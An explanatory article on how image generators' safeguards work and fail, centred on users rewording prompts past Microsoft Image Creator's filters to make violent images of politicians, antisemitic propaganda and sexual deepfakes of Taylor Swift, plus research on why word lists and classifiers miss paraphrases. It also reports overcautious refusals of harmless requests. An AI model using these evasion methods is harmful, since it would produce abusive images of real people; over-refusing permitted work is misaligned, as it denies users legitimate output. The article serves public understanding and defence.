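# Rewording Prompts to Get Past Image Generators' Filters: Violent and Non-Consensual Images of Real People

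## How does an image generator decide what to refuse?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Generators are now built into consumer products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and anyone who can type a sentence can use one. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's models.

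The companies that run image generators forbid certain pictures of real people and build safeguards, which are measures that stop a generator from making or delivering forbidden images. Users have still got such pictures from Microsoft's Image Creator and other products. Some reworded their requests, while others asked directly.

### The pictures at issue

A violent image shows an identifiable person injured, under attack or dead. An actor can agree to play a murder victim, but someone who never agreed to such an image has no say over it. Strangers may take it for news, and the person shown may reasonably take it for a threat.

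A demeaning image puts a person in a humiliating scene or mocks them for their race, religion, sex or body. People sometimes consent to ridicule, as comedians do on their own posters. When a person hasn't consented, someone else has chosen how the public sees them.

A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexualised picture, photographed or computer-generated, of an identifiable person who did not agree to it. With intimate images, consent alone separates a private matter among adults from sexual abuse.

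Company rules are stricter about non-consensual intimate images than about violent ones. Google Cloud, which sells software developers access to Google's models, bans non-consensual intimate imagery, hate speech and bullying outright. OpenAI allows violence in artistic or fictional settings and aims to block photorealistic gore only "in certain contexts", according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator the company built into ChatGPT that March. Neither a prompt nor an image shows whether the person pictured agreed to it, so safeguards have to rely on what software can detect, such as a name, a face or bare skin.

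### From the text box to the picture

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models that anyone can download, processes a prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall". A text encoder splits the prompt into short pieces, marks where it begins and ends, pads it to a fixed length and converts it into a grid of numbers. Training has linked these numbers to visual content, so prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar numbers even when they share few words.

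The picture itself starts as random noise, like the static on an untuned television. A neural network estimates how much of the current state is noise, removes some of it, and repeats this over many steps. At each step it makes one estimate using the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the gap between them:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + η × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

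The strength η, typically 7.5, multiplies the prompt's contribution. This moves the noise towards an image of a bicycle and a wall and away from what the model would generate without a prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels, and the product displays the image.

Models that work this way are called diffusion models. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a current one with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was trained on images paired with detailed captions. OpenAI switched from diffusion to an autoregressive model for its 2025 generator. An autoregressive model builds a picture by predicting each part from the parts before it, and in OpenAI's case the same model also writes the chat replies.

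The denoising process that produces a picture does not check whether the picture is allowed. Microsoft assumes that an image model can produce harmful content if a user asks for it, so it adds filters around the model.

Many generators can also edit an uploaded photograph. If a user uploads a picture of a bicycle and asks for a blue one, the model changes the paint and leaves the wall behind it alone. When a model works from text alone, it can reproduce only a likeness it picked up in training, usually that of a public figure. An uploaded photo supplies the likeness, so the subject can be a classmate or a former partner, and the prompt need not name anyone. Models are also getting better at preserving that likeness. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that people in reference photos stay more recognisable while the setting and style around them change, which is useful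 for family portraits but also makes fakes more convincing.

### Where a request can stop

A safeguard can let through a forbidden request or image (a miss) or block a permitted one (a false alarm). Most products use several safeguards, each working from different information, in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

The earliest safeguard is applied before any user types a prompt, when the developer chooses the training pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public account of that model's risks and safeguards, reports that the company filtered out the most explicit sexual and violent images. OpenAI retired the model in May 2026, but the card still gives one of the clearest lists of the layers of safeguards. Filtering the training data cannot stop a model from combining harmless things it has learned into something harmful. It can also introduce bias. Women made up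 a disproportionate share of the pictures that OpenAI's broad sexual-content filters removed, which biased the model against drawing women. OpenAI loosened those filters and added narrower ones aimed at the worst material.

The simplest check on the prompt is a word list, which blocks any request that contains a term on a fixed list. It is predictable and takes little compute, but it matches only spelling, so it blocks harmless requests that contain a listed word and allows harmful ones that don't.

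A prompt classifier is a trained model that scores the text for risk. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that it judges a numerical representation of the prompt instead of matching words, so it can flag a request that contains no listed term. It does poorly on kinds of risk that its training examples did not cover. It also has to predict the risk from the text alone, before the picture exists. While building DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that some prompts its text filter had flagged produced safe images, and some innocent prompts produced suggestive ones.

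In a product like ChatGPT, a chat model reads the user's message first and passes a request to the image generator, which gives the company another place to intervene. The chat model can refuse the request or rewrite the prompt, and it can use the conversation so far, whereas a word list checks only a single prompt. With DALL·E 3, rewriting replaced the names of public figures with general descriptions. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent 400 prompts, each naming an American politician, to three services every week for 18 weeks. After OpenAI's rewriting, only 1% of the prompts still named a politician. The rest of the scene changed little, with a weekly average similarity that never fell below 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical.

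Removing a person's name from the prompt does not guarantee that their face stays out of the image. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named, so OpenAI added a check for public figures in finished images.

An image classifier scores the finished picture before the user gets it. The advantage of checking at this stage is that the prompt's wording no longer matters, but the classifier has only the pixels and can overlook a small part of them. OpenAI tested its DALL·E 3 classifier for sexual content on 64 hard images, many with the offending material confined to a small area. The first version flagged one of them (1.6%). OpenAI then cleaned up the training labels, trained the classifier on ordinary photos with small offending patches pasted in, and had it examine three overlapping crops of each picture. The improved version flagged 50 of the 64 (78.1%).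 *TEA* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, notes that paraphrase can still get past both word lists and image classifiers.

More recent products use a larger model for these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before generation, followed by a "safety reasoning model" that checks the text, any uploaded photo and the finished picture against the company's rules. The company also analyses the photo and the instruction together. This makes sense for editing, because a harmless holiday photo and a short instruction that may be harmless by itself can produce a harmful image when combined.

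OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much is gained by checking both the prompt and the image. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check would have stopped 529 of those (77.2%), the image check 598 (87.3%), and the two together 658 (96.1%). The image check would have caught 129 that the prompt check missed, the prompt check would have caught 60 that the image check missed, and 27 would have got past both. If the two checks failed independently, about 20 would be expected to get past both. The actual number is somewhat higher, which suggests that some images are hard for both checks to catch.

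As a last safeguard, companies can act against a user's account. OpenAI compares uploads with a database of known child abuse images, reports confirmed matches to the American clearing house for such material and bans the user. It also suspends some accounts for repeated attempts at biological misuse. By reviewing an account, a company can find a pattern across requests that might each pass on their own, but the user may already have the pictures by then.

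### The price of caution

Any of these checks can be made stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks, which usually means fewer misses and more false alarms. OpenAI reported both kinds of error for its 2025 generator. It hired outside testers to try to break the safeguards, turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, and ran the test with and without refusals by the chat model.

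| Test material | Safeguards | No forbidden output | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' conversations | Checks on prompt and image | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside testers' conversations | The same, plus chat model refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Prompts based on real-world use | Checks on prompt and image | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Prompts based on real-world use | The same, plus chat model refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

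On the testers' material, the refusals cut misses from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised false alarms from 5.9% to 14.4%. The testers deliberately used borderline prompts, so permitted and forbidden requests resembled each other. On prompts closer to everyday use, the extra refusals caused almost no additional false alarms but also prevented very few misses.

Filters that block harmless images can hinder people doing ordinary work. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the company's image model had begun to block pictures of ordinary sleepwear, which makes it much less useful to a clothing shop. One complaint cannot show how common the problem is, but a filter that checks for bare skin could easily block a picture of a nightdress by mistake.

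Companies sometimes deliberately accept many false alarms. To enforce a ban on editing realistic photos of children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into those showing a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither, and tuned it to label uncertain cases as "child". On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it correctly labelled 97% of those showing children, but one in five of the images it labelled "child" belonged in another category. Few people would want it to miss more children in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the right balance is much less obvious for political cartoons.

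### One model behind several products

Most of the layers above are part of the product rather than the model. The model is the trained network that turns a prompt into an image, and the product is everything a company has built around it, including the text box, the filters and the account rules. Data filtering and any training to refuse or soften a request affect the model itself, so their effects carry over when another company uses it. Word lists and separate classifiers are part of the product, so another company using the same model may have different ones or none.

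Even one company's products can filter requests differently. Outside testers used DALL·E 3 both through ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI warned that the two did not always have the same safeguards and could produce different results. When OpenAI opened its next generator to developers, it let them choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive setting, and its current developer documentation still includes that choice. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a similar option for Imagen, an earlier image model. Developers can reduce the number of blocked requests, with a warning that more objectionable content may get through, and can use a separate setting to block people and faces altogether.

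Whoever runs a downloadable model decides what safeguards to add. The first widely used versions of Stable Diffusion had no built-in safety measures, according to Qi and colleagues. In the election study by Greene and colleagues, the art service StarryAI ran a modified version of a later Stable Diffusion model and blocked none of 7,200 requests for pictures of politicians. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, blocked 14.8% of the same requests on its own service, with nearly all the blocks in a few weeks around the vote. It had blocked almost nothing until late October 2024, when the rate jumped to about 64% without any clear change in its published policy.

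A single product can also use several models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Microsoft added its first in-house image model to Bing Image Creator and Copilot alongside two from OpenAI, DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. If Image Creator produces a forbidden picture, Microsoft's product has failed, but it takes further investigation to tell whether the fault lay in a model OpenAI trained or in the filters Microsoft put around it.

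## What happened with Microsoft's Image Creator?

In the autumn of 2023 Image Creator ran on a single model, OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Microsoft had launched the tool in its Bing search engine that March. It gave some users the new model in late September and opened it to everyone for free on 3 October. It also added the tool to Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows. On the Image Creator website, Microsoft told users that it had "controls in place to prevent the generation of harmful images".

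People found ways around those controls almost at once. The best documented case began with Josh McDuffie, a 30-year-old Canadian artist in an online community that made AI pictures, sometimes in very bad taste. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported it at the end of December in The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023).

### A prompt in ordinary English

In October McDuffie asked Image Creator for scenes of extreme violence, including mass shootings and beheadings. After some experimenting, he found a prompt that worked, which used carefully chosen English to describe the gore indirectly and contained no computer code. He then varied the prompt to see whom the tool would depict. It produced gory pictures of women and people from ethnic minorities, and then of celebrities and politicians. At that point McDuffie decided his experiments had gone too far.

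The pictures looked real enough to mislead people. Some showed Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Pope Francis with severe neck wounds, and others showed Sikh and Navajo people with similar or worse injuries. With a US general election less than a year away, Fowler worried about fake images of politicians, wounded or not.

Fowler made some of the pictures himself, so the case doesn't depend on McDuffie's word. The dated examples in the column run from 6 November to 26 December, which shows that the safeguards failed repeatedly over many weeks. Fowler deliberately left out the prompt. He also didn't report how many attempts succeeded, so the column doesn't establish how often the safeguards failed.

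### Reports that went nowhere

Three days before McDuffie stopped, Microsoft had opened a bug bounty for Bing's AI features, offering outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting flaws. McDuffie submitted his prompt. Two days later Microsoft rejected it, saying the report "does not meet Microsoft's requirement as a security vulnerability for servicing".

McDuffie wasn't sure whether getting past an image filter counted as a security vulnerability, so he reworded his report and submitted it again. Microsoft rejected that too. Fowler then submitted the prompt himself and received the same email. Security teams generally use "vulnerability" for a flaw that lets an attacker steal data or take control of a system. A prompt that produces a forbidden picture does neither, which may be why it didn't qualify for the bounty.

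Microsoft also had a form for reporting problematic content from Image Creator. Fowler filled it in and heard nothing for a week. He got an answer only after he called the company's chief communications officer.

Microsoft first said that some people were trying to use the technology "in ways that were not intended" and that it was investigating. On 27 November its spokesman Donny Turnbaugh said, "In this instance there is more we could have done", and added that the company was reviewing how it dealt with customer feedback. Fowler pressed Microsoft to explain how the prompt had got through. On 5 December it replied that the prompt "used very specific language to bypass our system", and that improved safety mechanisms would now stop this prompt and similar ones.

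The first half of that assurance was true, in that McDuffie's exact prompt no longer worked. But after he changed a few words, Image Creator again made pictures of people with injuries to their necks and faces, though it sometimes displayed a warning about unsafe content instead. The new pictures were less bloody but still gruesome. Fowler made one of Biden on 26 December, three weeks after Microsoft's email.

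Microsoft did not disclose what it had changed. The retest suggests that the fix targeted the original wording or something close to it, because an image classifier that reliably recognised the injuries would have caught the new pictures too. The occasional warnings suggest that some check on the output was running but missed too many images.

### The same model behind different filters

Fowler also tried the original prompt on about six competing generators, including some from tiny start-ups, and all but one refused it. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Microsoft, because McDuffie had developed the prompt by trial and error against its safeguards and nobody had put the same effort into defeating the others. But it still shows that even companies with a small fraction of Microsoft's resources could block this request.

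OpenAI's own version of DALL·E 3 refused the prompt. The pictures from Image Creator show that the model could draw the scene, so the most likely explanation is that the two products had different safeguards around the model. OpenAI had told reporters in October that Microsoft set its own safeguards for DALL·E 3.

Several of OpenAI's safeguards could explain the different results. OpenAI said at the time that it declined requests that named a public figure, refused messages that broke its rules and filtered every finished image. ChatGPT also rewrote users' prompts. Fowler's test doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, and outsiders couldn't confirm that the two companies ran identical copies of the model. Still, the result means Microsoft probably didn't need to wait for a retrained model to fix the problem. Fowler asked Microsoft why it didn't at least use its partner's guardrails,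 but the company didn't answer.

### Propaganda on 4chan

Microsoft had received public warnings about Image Creator before it dealt with McDuffie's prompt. On 6 October, three days after the general release, the investigative outlet Bellingcat reported that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were using Image Creator to make antisemitic propaganda. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes photorealistic caricatures of Orthodox Jewish men, some shown carrying out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Users shared a guide to making effective racist memes and advice on avoiding Microsoft's filters. On the board's politics section, 254 posts had mentioned the tool's web address since the start of October.

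Most of these pictures showed invented members of a group, unlike those of Biden or Clinton, but they had to pass the same safeguards. Bellingcat examined how these safeguards worked. Image Creator refused some prompts immediately, apparently using a word list, and stopped others after it had begun to make the picture. The first check consistently blocked some of the best-known terms connected with Nazi crimes but often accepted more specific terms from the same history.

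Bellingcat sent one such prompt, which placed a cartoon character in a Nazi setting, to Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. None of these competitors refused it, although nearly all the competitors in Fowler's comparison did better than Microsoft. The products differed more in what they drew. Image Creator consistently included more explicit Nazi symbols than the others, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out.

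DALL·E 3 followed complicated instructions better than its rivals, which was part of the problem. In one test it produced a recognisable Islamic State execution scene from a prompt that did not mention the group, while the other models got details wrong. It could also copy company logos accurately. One 4chan user obtained a realistic poster for a fake Pixar film about the Holocaust, with Pixar's and Disney's logos. Users have less need for forbidden words when a model follows descriptions well, and Bellingcat judged that Microsoft had not strengthened its moderation to match.

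Microsoft sent Bellingcat the same sentence about unintended uses that it later sent to Fowler, and said it was putting "a range of guardrails and filters" in place. It told Ars Technica that it was investigating and would act under its content policy. In November it announced a partnership with Tech Against Terrorism to combat violent extremist content made with AI.

The threads on 4chan continued. Media Matters' *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery* (2023) counted more than 300 cases in which users of the politics section had posted a link to the tool since late September. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, found at least 100,000 replies in those threads. Many replies contained a picture that appeared to be AI-made, but other generators may have produced some of these pictures. The number of replies is therefore better evidence of sustained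 interest than of how many pictures Image Creator made.

The threads warned newcomers that certain words would get them temporarily locked out, and linked to a document with tips for avoiding this. So the users knew about the word filter and had organised themselves to get past it. Some of the pictures they posted showed the singer Taylor Swift.

### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift spread across X, formerly Twitter. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it, according to figures from The Verge quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. For several days, X blocked all searches for her name.

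The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women. Its reporters had seen the images there a day before they went viral. They also found that the group used at least one free Microsoft generator, Microsoft Designer, a sister product of Image Creator that also relied on DALL·E 3.

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images further back, to 4chan. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that the first explicit AI image of Swift in the thread appeared on 6 January, 11 days before such images reached Telegram and 12 days before they reached X. The thread encouraged users to defeat the safeguards of DALL·E, Designer and Bing Image Creator. Users treated this as a game, complimenting each other's results and asking for the prompts. One complained that a prompt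 had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude. Users had held such contests daily for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*.

This evidence ties Microsoft's tools to the people who circulated the images, but it is weaker on which program made each picture. Platformer stated that Designer had created them, though Microsoft did not confirm that. OpenAI denied that anyone had made them with ChatGPT or through its API, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. That denial is compatible with what 404 Media found because it does not cover Microsoft's products, which ran OpenAI's model behind Microsoft's own filters.

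Microsoft acted faster this time. Platformer reported that the company blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports further protections in Designer but does not specify them. Microsoft said in its statement that its code of conduct prohibited adult and non-consensual intimate content, and that users who repeatedly tried to make such content could lose access. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the issue of deepfakes "alarming and terrible" in a television interview.

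Blocking terms connected with one singer could do little to protect anyone else. Graphika found that Swift was not the public figure the 4chan community targeted most often. Bloomberg reported that on 30 January users there were still asking each other for fake images of her, and at least one wanted a violent image. Cristina López G., the Graphika analyst, said that these users saw new restrictions "as just another obstacle to 'defeat'". In later work on fake sexual images of female athletes, López G. found that such communities were still adapting as mainstream generators tightened their limits and other AI tools became easier to get.

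### Shane Jones's complaint

While Fowler was corresponding with Microsoft's press office, a Microsoft engineer named Shane Jones was trying to report a similar problem. Jones led a software engineering team but did not work on the image generator, which he tested on his own initiative. In early December 2023 he found what he considered a way past some of DALL·E 3's guardrails.

Jones reported it on 1 December. Microsoft's security desk closed the case the same day, explaining that it monitored threats to the company's network and user accounts and suggesting that he try OpenAI's website. He reported it there on 9 December and heard nothing back. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the letter, and he reluctantly did. Jones sets out this history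 in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached.

On 30 January, with the Swift images still in the news, Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft and OpenAI both disputed his finding. Microsoft told GeekWire, a technology news site, that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products, and OpenAI gave a similar answer about its own systems. Microsoft also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. Jones replied that he had used them, and shared the email closing his case. Outsiders can't determine whether his techniques worked without seeing them.

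Jones's later evidence is easier to assess. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the board committee and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, about Copilot Designer, the new name for Bing Image Creator (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He gave the board an archive of more than 200 worrying images. Many required no clever wording. A plain request for a road accident sometimes returned a woman in her underwear beside the car, and a direct request for teenagers playing with assault rifles produced as many pictures as he wanted.

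Few of the examples in Jones's letters involve identifiable people, and he did not say how many attempts it took to produce the 200 images. But the examples show that months after its release, DALL·E 3 was still adding sexual content to Microsoft users' innocent requests, a known problem that no prompt check can catch. Jones said Microsoft's tool did "a pretty good job" of detecting pictures full of blood and gun violence, which fits Fowler's observation that the later images were less bloody.

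Jones was just as critical of how Microsoft handled reports. The address for its Office of Responsible AI forwarded messages to five employees and issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass reports about the product to the people who ran it. Between them, McDuffie, Fowler and Jones tried the bug bounty, the public feedback form, the security desk and the responsible AI office. None of these routes reliably delivered a complaint about a harmful picture to someone who could change the filters.

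Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer. When the company would not, he suggested adding warnings for users and changing the Android app's age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft had done neither by the time he wrote to the FTC. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter and declined to say more.

He also told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Copilot Designer. This agrees with Fowler's test.

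Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and changed the product within two days. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Copilot Designer began to refuse several of the requests he had publicised, including the one for armed teenagers. It also blocked the usual labels for both sides of the American abortion debate, which would stop someone from using them to make a harmless campaign poster. A new notice warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. CNBC reporters could still generate images of violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters. In a statement quoted by Neowin, Microsoft said it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place".

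These repairs resemble the one that followed McDuffie's report. Microsoft blocked the requests that outsiders had pointed out, but related requests still worked. Blocking known requests is a reasonable emergency measure, but the company then depends on outsiders to find the next failure, and for most of this period it had no reliable way to hear from them.

### What runs Image Creator now

Microsoft still has a product called Bing Image Creator, but the system that McDuffie and Jones tested is gone. In November 2025, Microsoft added its first in-house image model as an option alongside two from OpenAI, according to its *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). A successor began rolling out in Copilot and Image Creator in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2*.

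By July 2026, Image Creator ran on MAI Image 2.5 and was "100% in-house by default", according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. Microsoft announced a newer image model, MAI Image 2.7, at its Ignite conference in November, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026).

The results from 2023 and 2024 cannot show how often Image Creator fails today, because Microsoft has replaced the model and may have changed every filter around it. By default, Microsoft now supplies both the model and the filters, so a tester could no longer compare its safeguards with OpenAI's on the same model, as Fowler did.

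## Why do word lists and classifiers miss reworded requests?

Microsoft never explained how McDuffie's prompt got past its filters, or why changing a few words defeated the fix. But image generators commonly use word lists and classifiers as filters, and researchers have measured several of their known weaknesses.

### Spelling and meaning

A company can add a term to a word list in minutes, which makes lists useful in an emergency like the one over the Taylor Swift images, but a list matches only spelling.

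An image generator responds to what a prompt means, and a description can mean the same thing as a name. A request for "a large grey animal with a trunk" will usually produce an elephant, but a word list that contains only "elephant" won't stop it. The company could add "trunk", but that would also block prompts about trees, luggage and swimwear. There are many other ways to describe an elephant, and most of the words in them have innocent uses too.

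To measure how much naming a subject affects refusals, Sony researchers Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) sent 1,809 prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and company logos to 14 image models in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. Three of the models refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject. When a prompt described the subject without naming it, the average refusal rate across all 14 was 7–8%, though three downloadable models that refused nothing pulled that average down. A description also doesn't always produce the right face, and celebrities' likenesses appeared much less often than characters or logos.

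Lists also block innocent requests. In September 2023, according to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*, Bing Image Creator refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", even one for Julius Caesar with a cat. "Caesar" alone produced pictures of a Roman leader. The tool also accepted Caligula, Nero and Commodus, who have more violent histories. It refused Hitler and Stalin but allowed Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler.

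Microsoft replied that its approach might block prompts that "could be harmful even if not perceived that way", which did not explain why the two Romans' names were blocked. 404 Media wondered whether the tool associated Caesar with a famous painting of his murder, or whether a craze for jokes about the Roman Empire had set off some protection against abuse. Whatever the reason, the filter seems to have used a list of full names, since one that went by meaning would probably have treated "Caesar" and "Julius Caesar" alike.

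At that time the tool also blocked the names "Donald Trump" and "Joe Biden", but within a few months it had produced gory pictures of both men. Either Microsoft had changed the list by then or the list did not stop the requests.

Blocking a surname on its own catches more requests but affects more people. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes an experiment by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems. Before the 2024 European election, the group made 8,700 images with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3, using four harmless prompts, in English and German, for each German candidate from the main democratic parties. Midjourney refused any prompt containing "Trump", although many people share that surname. The generators also sometimes drew geese when a prompt mentioned the politician Alexandra Geese.

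The three generators refused to make 40 of the images, almost all of them for German prompts, and gave no reason. That is less than 0.5% of the total, but the prompts described such things as a candidate giving a speech. Kayser-Bril could not determine the cause, but the filters may have matched words by accident, since an ordinary word in one language can be spelled like an obscenity in another. An English list can also let forbidden requests through, because it will not contain a forbidden term's translation unless somebody adds it.

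### How a classifier scores a request

A classifier starts with an encoder, much like the one in an image generator. The encoder converts a prompt or picture into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Inputs with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

The classifier then needs a score. One method is to compare the new vector with stored vectors for known unsafe examples or concepts. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

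cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two vectors. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, which usually indicates unrelated meanings.

For example, multiplying the matching entries of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. If the second vector were (4, −3), the sum would be 12 − 12 = 0, which means no match.

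In the last step, the product blocks the request if the highest similarity is above a threshold. Stable Diffusion's image checker works this way, according to *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The checker compares each finished picture with a set of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual. Its encoder, CLIP, places text and pictures in the same space, so the checker can compare a picture directly with a written concept.

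Other classifiers learn a scoring rule instead of storing examples. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as an encoder followed by a small component that sorts its output into safe and unsafe. In the simplest version, this component multiplies each number in the encoder's output by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The threshold between safe and unsafe is commonly 0.5. Developers set the weights by training on examples that people have labelled. Some newer filters are general-purpose models that take a written policy and output a verdict in words.

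A paraphrase usually gets a vector close to the original's, but the two are rarely identical, so their scores can differ slightly. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier blocks a wording that scores 0.55 and accepts one that scores 0.45, although the generator may draw nearly the same picture for both.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging content reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) compared three image moderation tools with human judgements of 1,500 AI-made pictures and found that the default setting can make a reasonably good classifier look very poor.

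At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's moderation tool was right about 98.2% of the pictures it flagged as sexual. But it flagged only 30.4% of the pictures that people considered sexual. The researchers counted even mildly sexual pictures as harmful, so the miss rate is higher than if they had counted only serious cases.

They also measured how often OpenAI's tool gave a randomly chosen harmful picture a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. For sexual content, it did so 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The tool could tell the pictures apart fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the harmful ones, with some additional false alarms.

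For harmful stereotypes the figure was 47%, slightly worse than chance. Changing the threshold wouldn't help in that case, because if harmful pictures don't score higher than harmless ones, a lower threshold blocks more of both.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often whole products refuse harmless requests out of caution. They wrote 1,800 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, converted them into harmful counterparts, and counted how many of each set five systems refused.

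| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Systems that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. But DALL·E 3 through the API refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro did, which suggests that better filters can reduce both kinds of error. The researchers chose harmless prompts that were likely to be refused by mistake, so ordinary users would see far fewer of these refusals.

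Some results look like a problem with the score itself. For illegal activities, DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that some systems still depend heavily on sensitive keywords, whatever the context. Several of the systems refused a harmless request for a tutorial on destroying things with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

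Such mistakes still happen. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

### Four filters on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested four filters on their collection of 6,432 risky prompts. They generated two pictures from each prompt with an early version of Stable Diffusion and counted a failure if an automated detector found the forbidden content in either one.

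The first filter was a word list, the second was a prompt classifier, and the last two were image classifiers. One image classifier was for sexual content, and the other, Q16, sorts pictures into morally positive and negative. The table gives the failure rate, the share of prompts that still produced a forbidden picture.

| Content | No filter | Word list | Prompt classifier | Sexual-image classifier | Q16 | All four together |
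|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Blood | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 83.7% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Other disturbing content | 78.9% | 29.4% | 39.3% | 78.9% | 36.9% | 26.2% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
| Average of all 14 categories | 79.0% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% |

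The sexual-image classifier barely lowered the failure rate for bloody images, from 67.6% to 67.0%, and made no measurable difference to the "other disturbing" category. Q16 had the opposite strengths, stopping most of the bloody images but few of the pornographic ones. Neither did much to stop images of political figures, which makes sense because a politician's face is neither sexual nor violent.

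Combining all four filters eliminated explicit pornography in this test but helped much less in other categories. For political figures, adding the other three filters to the word list lowered the failure rate only from 17.8% to 17.7%. For blood, combining the filters lowered it only from 11.6% to 11.2%.

The word list had the lowest average of any single filter, but the test conditions favored it. Zhang and colleagues built the list from the test prompts themselves, using the 20 most frequent risky words for most categories and every name that appeared for political figures. They had also rewritten the prompts beforehand to make the forbidden content clear. Someone rewording a request to avoid a filter tries to hide that content, so a list would almost certainly do worse in practice.

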